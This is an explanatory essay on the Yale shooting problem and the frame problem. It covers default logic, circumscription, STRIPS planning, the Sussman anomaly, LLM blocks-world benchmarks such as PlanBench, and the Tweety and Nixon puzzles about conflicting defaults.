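# The Yale shooting problem and the use of toy puzzles in research on the frame problem

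## The frame problem and the logics built for it

The Yale shooting problem is a short scenario that researchers in artificial intelligence use to test logics for reasoning about actions. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University published it in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and fires it at a man named Fred, who is alive at the start. The leading logics of the time did not yield the conclusion that Fred dies. The scenario is one of a family of toy puzzles, most of them a few sentences long, on which researchers tested proposed solutions to the frame problem. The frame problem is how to describe in logic what actions change without listing everything they leave unchanged.

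*From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2008) traces the research programme that gave rise to the frame problem to a paper John McCarthy presented in 1958. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted a machine to hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and to choose its actions by drawing conclusions from them. To prove that a plan will work, such a machine needs premises about what each action changes, and far more premises about what it leaves unchanged.

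### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the programme its standard notation, the situation calculus, which represents change in logic by treating each action as a mapping from one situation to the next. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so the axioms give only some facts about it, using fluents, which are conditions whose truth can change over time, such as "q is at home". The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p performs action a in situation s.

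Their own example has two actions. Person p wants to talk to person q, looks up q's number in the telephone book, and dials it. Call the starting situation S0, the situation after the lookup S1, and the situation after the dialling S2. Slightly simplified, the premises are these:

- In S0, p has the telephone book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home.
- For every situation s, if p has the book in s and the book lists q, then p knows q's number in result(p, lookup, s).
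- For every situation s, if q is at home in s and p has a telephone in s, then p and q are in conversation in result(p, dial q's number, s).

It follows that p knows the number in S1. The next step is to apply the rule about dialling to S1, which requires that q be at home and that p still have the telephone in that situation. The premises establish both facts only for S0. They do not rule out that opening the book makes the telephone vanish, so the proof cannot continue.

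McCarthy and Hayes were able to continue the proof by adding to the rule about lookups that q stays in the same place and p keeps everything p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". A statement that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged is a frame axiom, and they warned that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them. For 20 actions and 50 fluents, that makes 1,000. The true figure is a little lower, because every useful action changes something. If each action changes two fluents, 40 axioms describe the effects and 960 describe the non-effects. Adding another action of the same kind then requires 48 more frame axioms, while adding a fluent instead requires up to 20.

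The axioms are numerous, and it is also hard to think of them all, as Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). Objects stay where they are when someone paints them, when the lights go on, when it thunders and when someone speaks. Some of the obvious axioms are also false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example that moving an object does not change its colour, which fails if the object is moved into a pot of paint. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) treats the difficulty as one of representation rather than ignorance about the world, and illustrates it with a room containing ten light bulbs. The room has 1,024 possible states, yet anyone describing a switch would mention only the bulb it controls and leave the listener to assume that the others stay as they are.

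Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem. Daniel Dennett in 1978 and Jerry Fodor in 1983 asked how a thinker with a great many beliefs knows which of them to reconsider after acting. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the cup's location and can ignore the room temperature, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. Checking every belief takes too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires a way to tell which are relevant, which may depend on anything. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. Because the problem is about relevance, a logic could eliminate all 960 frame axioms without solving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* describes this broad version as hard to distinguish from the general problem of formalizing common sense. The Yale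 shooting problem and its successors belong to the technical problem of how to write the axioms.

### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

People who reason about change seem to use one general rule in place of the thousand axioms: an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A conclusion C follows from premises Γ when C is true in every model of Γ, that is, in every interpretation of the symbols that makes all of Γ true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of these models, so C is still true in all that remain.

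If we write inertia as a plain axiom, "every fluent true before an action is true after it", the first action that makes a true fluent false produces a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. We can instead write the exceptions into the axiom, but then a proof has to show that none of them holds, and the list has no natural end. McCarthy and Hayes began such a list for the telephone call: someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, p may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. This difficulty with the preconditions of actions later became known as the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes sketched a remedy, in which one may conclude "probably Φ" from "normally Φ" if Φ is consistent with what has gone before, but warned that the idea was very tentative.

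The sketch required a nonmonotonic logic, one in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Sandewall made an early proposal at a workshop in 1971. His rules had the form "A, unless B, therefore C", where "unless B" means that B is not provable. He saw at once that such rules can conflict. Given A, the rules "A, unless B, therefore C" and "A, unless C, therefore B" block each other, so the conclusion depends on which is applied first. The rules are also circular, since what one can prove depends on which rules apply, and which rules apply depends on what one can prove. At a conference in 1975, Ivan Kramosil argued that rules of this kind were either meaningless or added nothing. Reiter answered that Kramosil's proof used a wrong definition of "theorem", but admitted that nobody yet had the right one.

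In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a special issue to the subject, with three different logics in it. A one-step example from Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, is enough to show how they were supposed to work. Alice is in a room and Bob is not. Bob enters. Writing In₀ for being in the room beforehand and In₁ for being in it afterwards, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the facts are

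In₀(Alice), ¬In₀(Bob), Enter(Bob), and, for every x, Enter(x) → In₁(x).

Classical logic yields In₁(Bob). It does not yield In₁(Alice), because nothing says that Alice stayed.

### Default logic

Reiter's default logic adds a new kind of inference rule to ordinary axioms. A default is a rule that licenses a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it, and Reiter wrote it in the form

α : Mβ₁, …, Mβₙ / γ

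Here α is the premise, the β's are the justifications and γ is the conclusion; M stands for "it is consistent to assume". A reasoner who believes α, and believes nothing that rules out any of the β's, may conclude γ.

Reiter avoided the circularity by having the reasoner guess the complete set of conclusions and then check the guess. Let F be the axioms, D the defaults, and E the guess. *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Groningen, defines the test using the smallest set S that contains F, all of S's classical consequences, and the conclusion of every default in D whose premise is in S and whose justifications E does not contradict. If S equals E, then E is an extension of the theory.

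An equivalent version on the University of Groningen slides is easier to compute by hand. To test a guess E, it starts with E₀ = F. Each later stage adds the classical consequences of the previous stage, along with the conclusion γ of every default whose α is in the previous stage and none of whose β's has its negation in E. The consistency check uses the whole of E rather than the stage reached so far. E is an extension exactly when the union of the stages equals E.

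A theory may have several extensions. Lifschitz gives the axiom "p and q" with the two defaults p : Mr / r and p : M¬r / ¬r. One candidate for an extension is the set E of consequences of p, q and r. The default for r applies because E does not contain ¬r, and the default for ¬r is blocked because E contains r. The stages rebuild E, so it is an extension. By the same reasoning, so is the set of consequences of p, q and ¬r. The set of consequences of p and q alone is not an extension, because relative to it both defaults apply and together produce a contradiction. A default theory entails a formula when the formula belongs to every extension, so this theory entails neither r nor ¬r. In 1978 Reiter had called theories with such rival outcomes "clearly unacceptable", but he had given up that view by 1980.

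Some theories also have no extension. One example is the theory consisting only of the default : Mp / ¬p. If a guess lacks ¬p, the default applies and adds it. If a guess contains ¬p, the default is blocked, and nothing else supports ¬p. Reiter therefore favoured normal defaults, in which the only justification is the conclusion itself, and proved that a theory whose defaults are all normal always has an extension.

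His solution to the frame problem was a normal default. For the room it comes in two halves:

In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)

¬In₀(x) : M ¬In₁(x) / ¬In₁(x)

One candidate extension, E, consists of the consequences of the facts plus In₁(Alice). The premise In₀(Alice) is among the facts and E does not contain ¬In₁(Alice), so the upper default adds In₁(Alice). The lower default would keep Bob outside, but E contains In₁(Bob), which blocks it. E is therefore an extension. No rule or axiom can produce ¬In₁(Alice), so In₁(Alice) is in every extension, and the theory entails that Alice is still in the room.

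If the example also includes Carol, who was outside at the start, the lower default gives ¬In₁(Carol). If one then learns that Carol entered as well, In₁(Carol) follows from the axioms, the default no longer applies to her, and the earlier conclusion is withdrawn. Classical logic does not allow this retraction. In the full situation calculus, a single schema covers every fluent and every action: if R holds of x in s, then R holds of x after the action, provided that this is consistent.

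### Circumscription

McCarthy kept the language of classical logic but changed which models determine what follows from a theory. He liked to work on small examples, which he called his "drosophila" after the geneticists' fruit fly. One was the old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in one boat. Someone who proposes walking over a bridge has broken no stated rule but has plainly misunderstood the puzzle. The listener is supposed to assume that there is no bridge because the puzzle does not mention one. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy described this step as jumping to the conclusion that the objects that can be shown to have a certain property are the only ones that have it.

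McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, put the method to work mainly on one kind of predicate. The abnormality predicate Ab marks exceptions to a default. For the room, inertia becomes two ordinary axioms (∧ stands for "and"):

In₀(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → In₁(x)

¬In₀(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ¬In₁(x)

Anyone who is not abnormal stays in or stays out. On their own these axioms settle nothing about Alice, who might be abnormal. Circumscription removes that possibility by keeping only the minimal models. One model is smaller than another if the two agree on everything held fixed and the set of abnormal things in the one is a proper subset of the set in the other. A model of the axioms is minimal if no model of the axioms is smaller. A conclusion follows when it is true in all minimal models. McCarthy could also say this inside logic, with a formula that quantifies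 over predicates. If A(Ab, In₁) is the conjunction of all the axioms, its circumscription is

A(Ab, In₁) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p ⊂ Ab]

In words, the axioms hold, and no substitution of p for Ab and z for In₁ satisfies them with only a proper subset of the exceptions.

With only Alice and Bob in the domain, one can write out all the cases. Bob was outside and is now inside, so he is abnormal in every model. That leaves Alice:

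| Alice afterwards | Alice abnormal? | Abnormal set | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the room | no | {Bob} | minimal |
| in the room | yes | {Alice, Bob} | not minimal |
| gone | yes | {Alice, Bob} | not minimal |
| gone | no | – | violates the inertia axiom |

Alice is in the room in the only minimal model, so circumscription gives the right answer. It does so only because In₁ can vary between the models being compared. If In₁ were held fixed, a model in which Alice has gone could be compared only with others in which she has gone. She has to be abnormal in all of them, so that model would count as minimal too. The conclusions therefore depend on what the person using the method chooses to let vary.

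"Smaller" here means being a proper subset, not having fewer members. If one model's only abnormal object is a and another's are b and c, the two models are not comparable, and both can be minimal. This doesn't matter in the Alice and Bob example, since {Bob} is a subset of {Alice, Bob}. In the situation calculus, however, Ab applies to a fluent, an action and a situation together, so each change at each step is a separate exception, and two histories can easily have abnormal sets neither of which includes the other.

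The third logic in the 1980 issue came from Jon Doyle and McDermott, who later helped devise the Yale shooting problem. Doyle had built a program called a truth maintenance system, which recorded the reasons for each of its beliefs and withdrew a belief when its reasons failed. The two wanted a logic to match it. Their language includes an operator M, meaning "it is consistent that", so they can write inertia as a formula, In₀(x) ∧ M In₁(x) → In₁(x), where Reiter uses a rule. As in default logic, a fixed-point test picks out the acceptable sets of conclusions. Nothing contradicts Alice's still being in the room, so M In₁(Alice) holds, and the formula then gives In₁(Alice).

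### Confidence without a worked domain

All three logics give the results their inventors wanted on examples of this size, and the gain looked enormous. Reiter wrote in 1978 that the frame default makes the usual frame axioms unnecessary. With 20 actions and 50 fluents, one schema replaces nearly a thousand sentences. McCarthy listed the frame problem among the applications of circumscription. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, everyone working on the problem at first expected to solve it by minimizing change.

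There was little evidence that these logics would solve the frame problem. McCarthy wrote axioms for a small world of blocks that could be moved and painted, and hoped that in all minimal models moving a block would leave the other blocks in place and every colour unchanged. Lifschitz describes this as a conjecture, and it turned out to be false. Reiter's 1980 paper did not apply the frame default to a particular domain. Testing whether the default gave the right answers required writing axioms for a few actions in a row and working out the extensions by hand, since nobody at the time knew of a program that could do it. According to Lifschitz, no one had tried this even by 1987.

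## Blocks world and the Sussman anomaly in planning

Ten years before the three logics of 1980 appeared, researchers who built planners had found a way to avoid frame axioms. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to a goal. Many early planners worked in the blocks world, which McCarthy later chose for circumscription. It consists of a table, a few blocks and an arm that moves one block at a time. The arm can move a block only if nothing stands on it. It can put the block on the table, which always has room, or on another block with nothing on top.

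### Add lists and delete lists

In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented a planner for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. They had given their reasons in a technical note with the same title (Nilsson and Fikes 1970). Cordell Green had built a problem solver that found plans by proving theorems about situations, much as McCarthy had proposed. Green's program needed an axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves. Worse, after each move it considered, it might have to prove again that a given box was still where it had been.

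STRIPS uses logic only for questions about a single state, such as whether the goal holds in it. Change happens outside the logic. A state is a list of formulas, and each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. To apply an action, the program checks that the precondition follows from the current list, copies the list, removes what the delete list names and inserts what the add list names. Everything else stays in the copy. In the standard modern encoding, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reproduces, picking up a block x from the table looks like this:

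- Precondition: x is clear, x is on the table, the arm is empty.
- Delete list: x is clear, x is on the table, the arm is empty.
- Add list: the arm is holding x.

With three blocks, this encoding has 16 fluents: six of the form "x is on y", three each for whether a block is on the table, is clear and is held, and one for whether the arm is empty. Picking up a block changes four of them, and the other twelve need no axioms. With ten blocks there are 121 fluents, and picking up a block still changes only four.

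Nilsson and Fikes called the updating procedure "extra-logical", and it does not solve the problem McCarthy and Hayes had posed. STRIPS keeps the formula for a box's position on its list without ever inferring that the box is still there. The procedure also runs only forwards, so a reasoner who finds a box in a new place cannot use it to work out what happened. Moving a box can also make derived formulas false, such as "box 1 is next to box 2" when this was inferred from the positions of the two boxes. Nilsson and Fikes therefore attached to each derived formula the basic formulas it rested on, so that the program could check whether they were still on the list. This was good enough for a robot that knew its starting state and made all the changes itself, and planning researchers turned to the search for plans.

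### Two goals that interfere

In his 1973 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gerald Sussman described HACKER, a program that wrote small procedures for stacking blocks, ran them in simulation and repaired the ones that failed. HACKER started from the assumption that two goals can be achieved one after the other. If achieving one of them undid the other, it tried the opposite order. While experimenting with HACKER, Allen Brown found a three-block problem for which neither order works, which became known as the Sussman anomaly.

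At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

Suppose the planner begins with A on B. A is not clear, so it moves C to the table and then puts A onto B. Now it needs B on C, but it cannot move B without first taking A off. If it begins instead with B on C, both blocks are clear and one move is enough. The blocks then form a tower with B on top, C in the middle and A at the bottom, and the planner has to take the whole tower apart to get at A. A planner that refuses to undo an achieved goal is stuck in either case. One that is willing to undo it and achieve it again does get there, by a detour:

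| Goal taken first | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Interleaved | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The shortest plan takes three moves, since A and B both have to move and A cannot move until C has. The planner begins working toward the goal of A on B by moving C from A to the table, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. A planner that completes one goal before starting on the other cannot produce this plan, however well it plans for each goal alone.

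### From repairs to a theorem

By 1975 three researchers had each proposed a fix for the anomaly. Richard Waldinger's method was to plan for one goal and then look for a place inside that plan to achieve the other. The plan for getting A on B is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Moving B onto C at the end would disturb A, so the method carries the goal of having B on C back over the last step. This is goal regression, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues define as finding the weakest condition before an action that guarantees the goal after it. Moving A onto B does not change what B stands on, so B will be on C afterwards if and only if it is on C beforehand. B and C are both clear at that earlier point, so inserting the move of B onto C there completes the plan.

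Austin Tate's INTERPLAN recorded which goal each step served and how long each achieved goal had to stay true. When two goals conflicted, it used this record to find another order, which could involve moving a preparatory step, such as clearing A, earlier in the plan.

Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH started with the steps in no order at all and added an ordering only where two steps conflicted. Sussman's problem calls for three steps, and the conflicts between them settle the order:

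- A must be clear before it can move, so C goes to the table before A goes onto B.
- Putting A onto B covers B, and B must be clear to move, so B goes onto C before A goes onto B.
- Putting B onto C covers C, and C must be clear to move, so C goes to the table before B goes onto C.

Only the three-move plan satisfies all of these. However, NOAH did not revisit its choices, so it could miss a solution. Tate's next planner, NONLIN, could return to a choice and try the alternative.

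Sacerdoti's idea grew into partial-order planning, in which a plan is a set of steps together with only those ordering constraints that it needs. Such a plan is harder to check than a simple sequence. Ten steps with no constraints between them can run in 3,628,800 orders, and the plan is correct only if every one of them works. David Chapman showed in 1987 how to check a plan without listing the orders. Leaving aside steps whose objects are still undecided, his criterion is that a condition p is guaranteed to hold at a given point in the plan exactly when

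1. p holds at the start or some step that must come earlier makes it true, and
2. for every step that could come earlier and makes p false, there is a step that must fall between it and the given point and makes p true again.

B must be clear when the arm moves it onto C, and it is clear at the start. If the plan leaves open whether A goes onto B before or after that move, A could go first and cover B, and no later step is certain to uncover it. The criterion fails until the planner adds the constraint that B moves onto C before A goes onto B.

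Chapman built a planner called TWEAK around the criterion. He proved that every plan it returns is correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. This theorem about a whole class of problems came fourteen years after the three-block counterexample. Chapman acknowledged how much the theorem depended on add and delete lists. If an action's effects can vary with the circumstances, checking a plan becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

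Partial-order planners led the field until the mid-1990s. Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, turned out to be much faster, as did a generation of planners that search through complete states using numerical estimates.

### What makes the blocks world hard

Finding some plan in the blocks world is easy, because a plan can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so n blocks need at most 2n moves, and a program can produce the plan with almost no search.

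Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan in blocks world is NP-hard, and they showed that the difficulty comes from what they called deadlocks. Suppose P stands on Q and R stands on S, and the goal is to have P on S and R on Q. Neither P nor R can go straight to its destination, because each destination lies under the other block. One of them has to be moved to the table first, so the plan takes three moves instead of two. In a large problem many deadlocks overlap, and finding the shortest plan depends on choosing the fewest blocks to move to the table that will release them all.

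Sussman's problem contains no deadlock. C can go straight to its final place on the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A planner can find this three-move solution by moving any block that can go directly to its final position and, when none can, putting a block on the table. Gupta and Nau proved that a rule of this kind finds a shortest plan whenever there are no deadlocks, whether or not the goals interfere. The interference that made the anomaly famous therefore does not explain why the blocks world is hard, although it did expose a real defect in planners of the early 1970s.

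One standard way to estimate the difficulty of a planning task is to treat every delete list as empty, so that no action makes a true fact false. The anomaly then disappears, because B still counts as clear after A is placed on it. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used such an estimate to rank 126 blocks-world tasks and compared the ranking with the true lengths of the shortest plans. The rank correlation was 0.894, where 1 is perfect agreement. All these tasks had solutions of ten actions or fewer, so the result provides little evidence about larger ones.

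### PlanBench and the disguised blocks world

In 1998 a committee led by McDermott, who had been Sussman's doctoral student, published the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common notation for planning tasks that kept the add and delete lists of STRIPS. Planning competitions adopted the language and used the blocks world as one of their standard domains. Researchers therefore already had a supply of tasks whose answers a program could check when they began to ask whether large language models can plan.

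Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) created *PlanBench* because most existing evidence about models' planning came from household tasks, in which a model might recall a familiar routine instead of working out a plan. In the benchmark, the model receives the rules of a domain in plain English and a solved example, then must produce a plan for a new case. A program translates the answer back into formal notation and simulates it. Plan generation is one of eight kinds of test. In others, the model must check a plan, repair one after an unexpected event, or predict the state that a series of actions leads to. The blocks-world set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks.

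The early scores were poor. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 34.3% of the tasks. It predicted the resulting state correctly in 31.8%, although prediction requires no planning, only tracking what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

PlanBench also includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another is said to "crave" it. This does not affect a conventional planner, which ignores what the words mean. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that the best ordinary language model of the time solved 62.6% of the plain tasks, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain tasks and 52.8%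 of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of a set of 110 larger plain tasks with six to twenty blocks.

Newer models have overtaken these results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a paper that now covers models released in 2026, used fresh tasks with up to 477 blocks. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. Out of 45 blocks-world tasks, the numbers solved were:

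| System | Plain names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 29 | 29 |
| LAMA (planner) | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a planner, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on PlanBench's own disguised tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. Each run used 50 problems, and another language model graded the answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but sampling error cannot explain a gap that wide. Systems that combine a language model with symbolic methods do at least as well. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that such a system, running the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, solved every instance of four versions of the blocks world, two of them disguised.

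Researchers disagree about what disguising the names measures. According to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the drop in scores confirms that the models exploit knowledge of the world and do not search symbolically. That fits DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 19 tasks to 3. It also fits an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, which fell from 67.5% to 40.0% on the same 40 tasks when Debnath and colleagues renamed everything. The paper's explanation poorly fits the Gemini models, one of which did better with random names than with plain ones.

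Disguising a planning task with new names is an imperfect test, though. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly recognized the blocks world behind the random names, so some of its success may come from having seen the domain in training. But in four other domains that it never recognized, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before the renaming. Names that are real words can also mislead a model. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B with 15 sets of names, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words told a coherent story of their own, such as one about planting and harvesting. A low score on a disguised task can therefore mean that the words misled the model, not that it can't plan without familiar ones.

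The complexity results are also relevant to the high scores. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This strategy needs hardly any search, though it does require keeping accurate track of the blocks over hundreds of steps, which earlier models could not do.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked for more and compared Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the shortest possible ones. In their main tasks the goal is a single tower, and no two of its blocks start in the same stack. The minimum number of actions is then

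2 × (number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1),

because each covering block takes two actions to remove and each goal block after the lowest takes two to stack. The goals do not interfere, so this is the part of the blocks world where even shortest plans are easy. Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, but in the series that increased the number of goal blocks it did so for only 21% of the tasks. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each stack, it still solved about 58% of the tasks, as before. The share of optimal plans fell to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long.

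### A good counterexample and a poor yardstick

The blocks world helped planning when researchers used it to refute a general claim. The Sussman anomaly, which anyone can check with three coins, showed that an assumption built into a generation of planners was false. Because the example contained nothing else, there was little room to argue about what had gone wrong. The repairs, Sacerdoti's way of ordering steps and Chapman's criterion, apply to any domain that can be described by add and delete lists. PlanBench's disguised blocks world, despite its flaws, refuted the claim that early language models were planning when they stacked blocks.

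The blocks world was a less useful guide to where the difficulties of planning lie. Its planner knows the whole state, nothing happens unless the planner acts, and every action has the same effect each time. Researchers working in that setting had little reason to give up add and delete lists, which Chapman thought severely limited the usefulness of planners like his own. The Sussman anomaly also drew attention to interference between goals, and nearly twenty years passed before Gupta and Nau showed that the hard part was elsewhere.

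Scores on the blocks world have the same weakness, but researchers still collect them. *AlgoPilot* (November 2026) includes both the plain and the disguised version among its test tasks. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three conventional planners at stacking blocks, but in Rovers, a domain about vehicles that collect samples and send back data, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the planner LAMA solved 34.

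## Tweety, Nixon and conflicting defaults

Problems with the nonmonotonic logics of 1980 appeared before anyone tested them on a series of actions. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky argued that logic, including nonmonotonic logic, was unsuited to common sense. His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and an open-ended list of other exceptions. McCarthy wrote *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) in response, and a bird named Tweety became the usual test of how a logic handles exceptions.

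Nothing happens in these puzzles. They consist of a few rules with exceptions and an individual to whom the rules apply. In the troublesome version Tweety is a penguin. With Ab₁ for being abnormal as a bird and Ab₂ for being abnormal as a penguin, the axioms are

Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab₁(x) → Flies(x)

Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ab₂(x) → ¬Flies(x)

Penguin(x) → Bird(x)

Penguin(Tweety)

Everyone expects the conclusion that Tweety does not fly. If circumscription minimizes both kinds of abnormality together, the possibilities are these:

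| Tweety | Abnormal as a bird? | Abnormal as a penguin? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not fly | yes | no | minimal |
| flies | no | yes | minimal |
| does not fly | yes | yes | not minimal |
| flies | yes | yes | not minimal |

Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, so one of the two rules has to fail. The first two rows contain one exception each, and neither set of exceptions includes the other. Circumscription therefore implies only that Tweety is abnormal in one way or the other, which doesn't settle whether Tweety flies. If both rules are normal defaults, default logic doesn't settle it either, because there are two extensions and Tweety flies in only one of them.

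### Four ways to favour the penguin rule

McCarthy handled such cases by adding what he called a cancellation of inheritance axiom, which switches off the more general rule. Here it is Penguin(x) → Ab₁(x). The second row of the table now violates the axioms, and the first is the only minimal one. Each further kind of flightless bird requires two axioms, one to cancel the bird rule and one to state its own, and the writer must also know which rule to cancel. Shortly before the deadline for a 1984 workshop, McCarthy noticed a case where he had left out a cancellation. In this case, things in general normally do not fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. He had cancelled the rule about things in general for birds but had not stated that canaries are birds, so circumscription could not settle whether Tweety flies.

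Reiter had claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, conceded that this seems true only if one ignores how defaults interact. Among their examples were the Québécois, who are all Canadians. Canadians are typically native English speakers and the Québécois typically are not. The two researchers proposed to "patch" the general default by writing the exception into its justification, and published the idea more widely the next year in *On Interacting Defaults*. For birds the patched default is

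Bird(x) : M(¬Penguin(x) ∧ Flies(x)) / Flies(x)

The default applies to an ordinary bird because the assumption that it flies and is not a penguin is consistent with what is known. For Tweety, that assumption contradicts the facts, so the default does not apply, and in the only extension Tweety does not fly. A default whose justification contains its conclusion and a further condition is called semi-normal.

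Semi-normal defaults lack the guarantees that made normal ones attractive. A theory that contains them may have no extension. Adding a default can also remove conclusions that the old ones supported, whereas if all the defaults are normal, every old extension is contained in a new one. For instance, the semi-normal default : M(A ∧ B) / B on its own gives B, but if : M¬A / ¬A is added, the only extension contains ¬A and lacks B.

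The practical problem is probably worse. The designer has to rewrite the bird default for each newly noticed exception, such as an oil-covered bird, and check each new default against the existing ones. A hundred defaults make 4,950 pairs to check. Reiter and Criscuolo suggested a program that would look for conflicting defaults and have the designer choose which conclusion to prefer.

One can sometimes keep the defaults normal by adding the default that birds are typically not penguins and restricting the bird rule to birds that are not penguins. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, favoured normal defaults and thought the more general kind brought much intricacy "with rather little to show for it". But this method requires a suitable extra default. All 21-year-olds are adults, and adults are typically married, but the extra default here would be that adults are typically not 21, which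 hardly anyone would write down as a rule.

Prioritized circumscription keeps the same rules but changes how models are compared. It minimizes Ab₂ first and uses Ab₁ only to compare models that tie on Ab₂. In the first row of the table, Tweety is an abnormal bird but a normal penguin, so that row beats the second. McCarthy hoped this would be the most natural variant of circumscription, but he had no general method for stating the priorities. Somebody has to rank the rules, and this is still common practice. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), for example, a language model translates text into logical rules, and its instructions include a line declaring that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule.

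Researchers working on inheritance networks tried to derive the ranking from the facts themselves. An inheritance network is a diagram with links from individuals to classes and from classes to wider classes or properties. "Penguin" counts as more specific than "bird" because a link runs from "penguin" to "bird", and when defaults conflict, the one for the more specific class takes precedence. Poole (1985) used the same preference, known as specificity, to conclude that Edna the emu does not fly.

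Early programs approximated specificity by taking the shortest path. The path from Tweety to "does not fly" has two links, through "penguin", and the path from Tweety to "flies" has three. The method fails if someone adds a direct link from Tweety to "bird", which is true but redundant, because both paths then have two links. In *A Clash of Intuitions*, Touretzky, Horty and Thomason made this point with Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are grey, royal elephants are not, and a redundant link from Clyde to "elephant" makes the shortest-path method fail. David Touretzky's remedy was to compare the positions of classes in the network instead of the lengths of paths. "Royal elephant" lies on a path from Clyde to "elephant", with or without the extra link, so its rule preempts the rule for elephants.

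The networks have this preference built in, but their language is so limited that it cannot even be used to state that a bird is either a penguin or an ostrich. McCarthy therefore wrote general axioms about classes and properties to bring the same preference into circumscription. In *Tractable Theories of Multiple Defeasible Inheritance in Ordinary Nonmonotonic Logics*, Haugh substantially revised these axioms after finding that they gave unintuitive results and, when generalized, unintended models.

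### The Nixon diamond

Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Researchers call the example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its network. Circumscription gives two minimal models, one in which Nixon is an exceptional Quaker and one in which he is an exceptional Republican. With normal defaults, default logic likewise gives two extensions. Having two answers seems right here, because the premises don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist.

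Replacing "penguin" with "Quaker", "bird" with "Republican" and "flies" with "is not a pacifist" turns the table for Tweety into the table for Nixon. A method that considers only which rules an individual breaks therefore has to treat the two cases alike, so it either leaves open whether Tweety flies or makes Nixon a pacifist. The cases differ because all penguins are birds but not all Quakers are Republicans, and the axiom that all penguins are birds has no effect on the table.

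There is a good reason to let that axiom matter. If the bird rule always took precedence over the penguin rule, the penguin rule would never apply, and stating it would be pointless. The Quaker rule, by contrast, is useful whichever way one decides about Nixon, since it still covers Quakers who are not Republicans.

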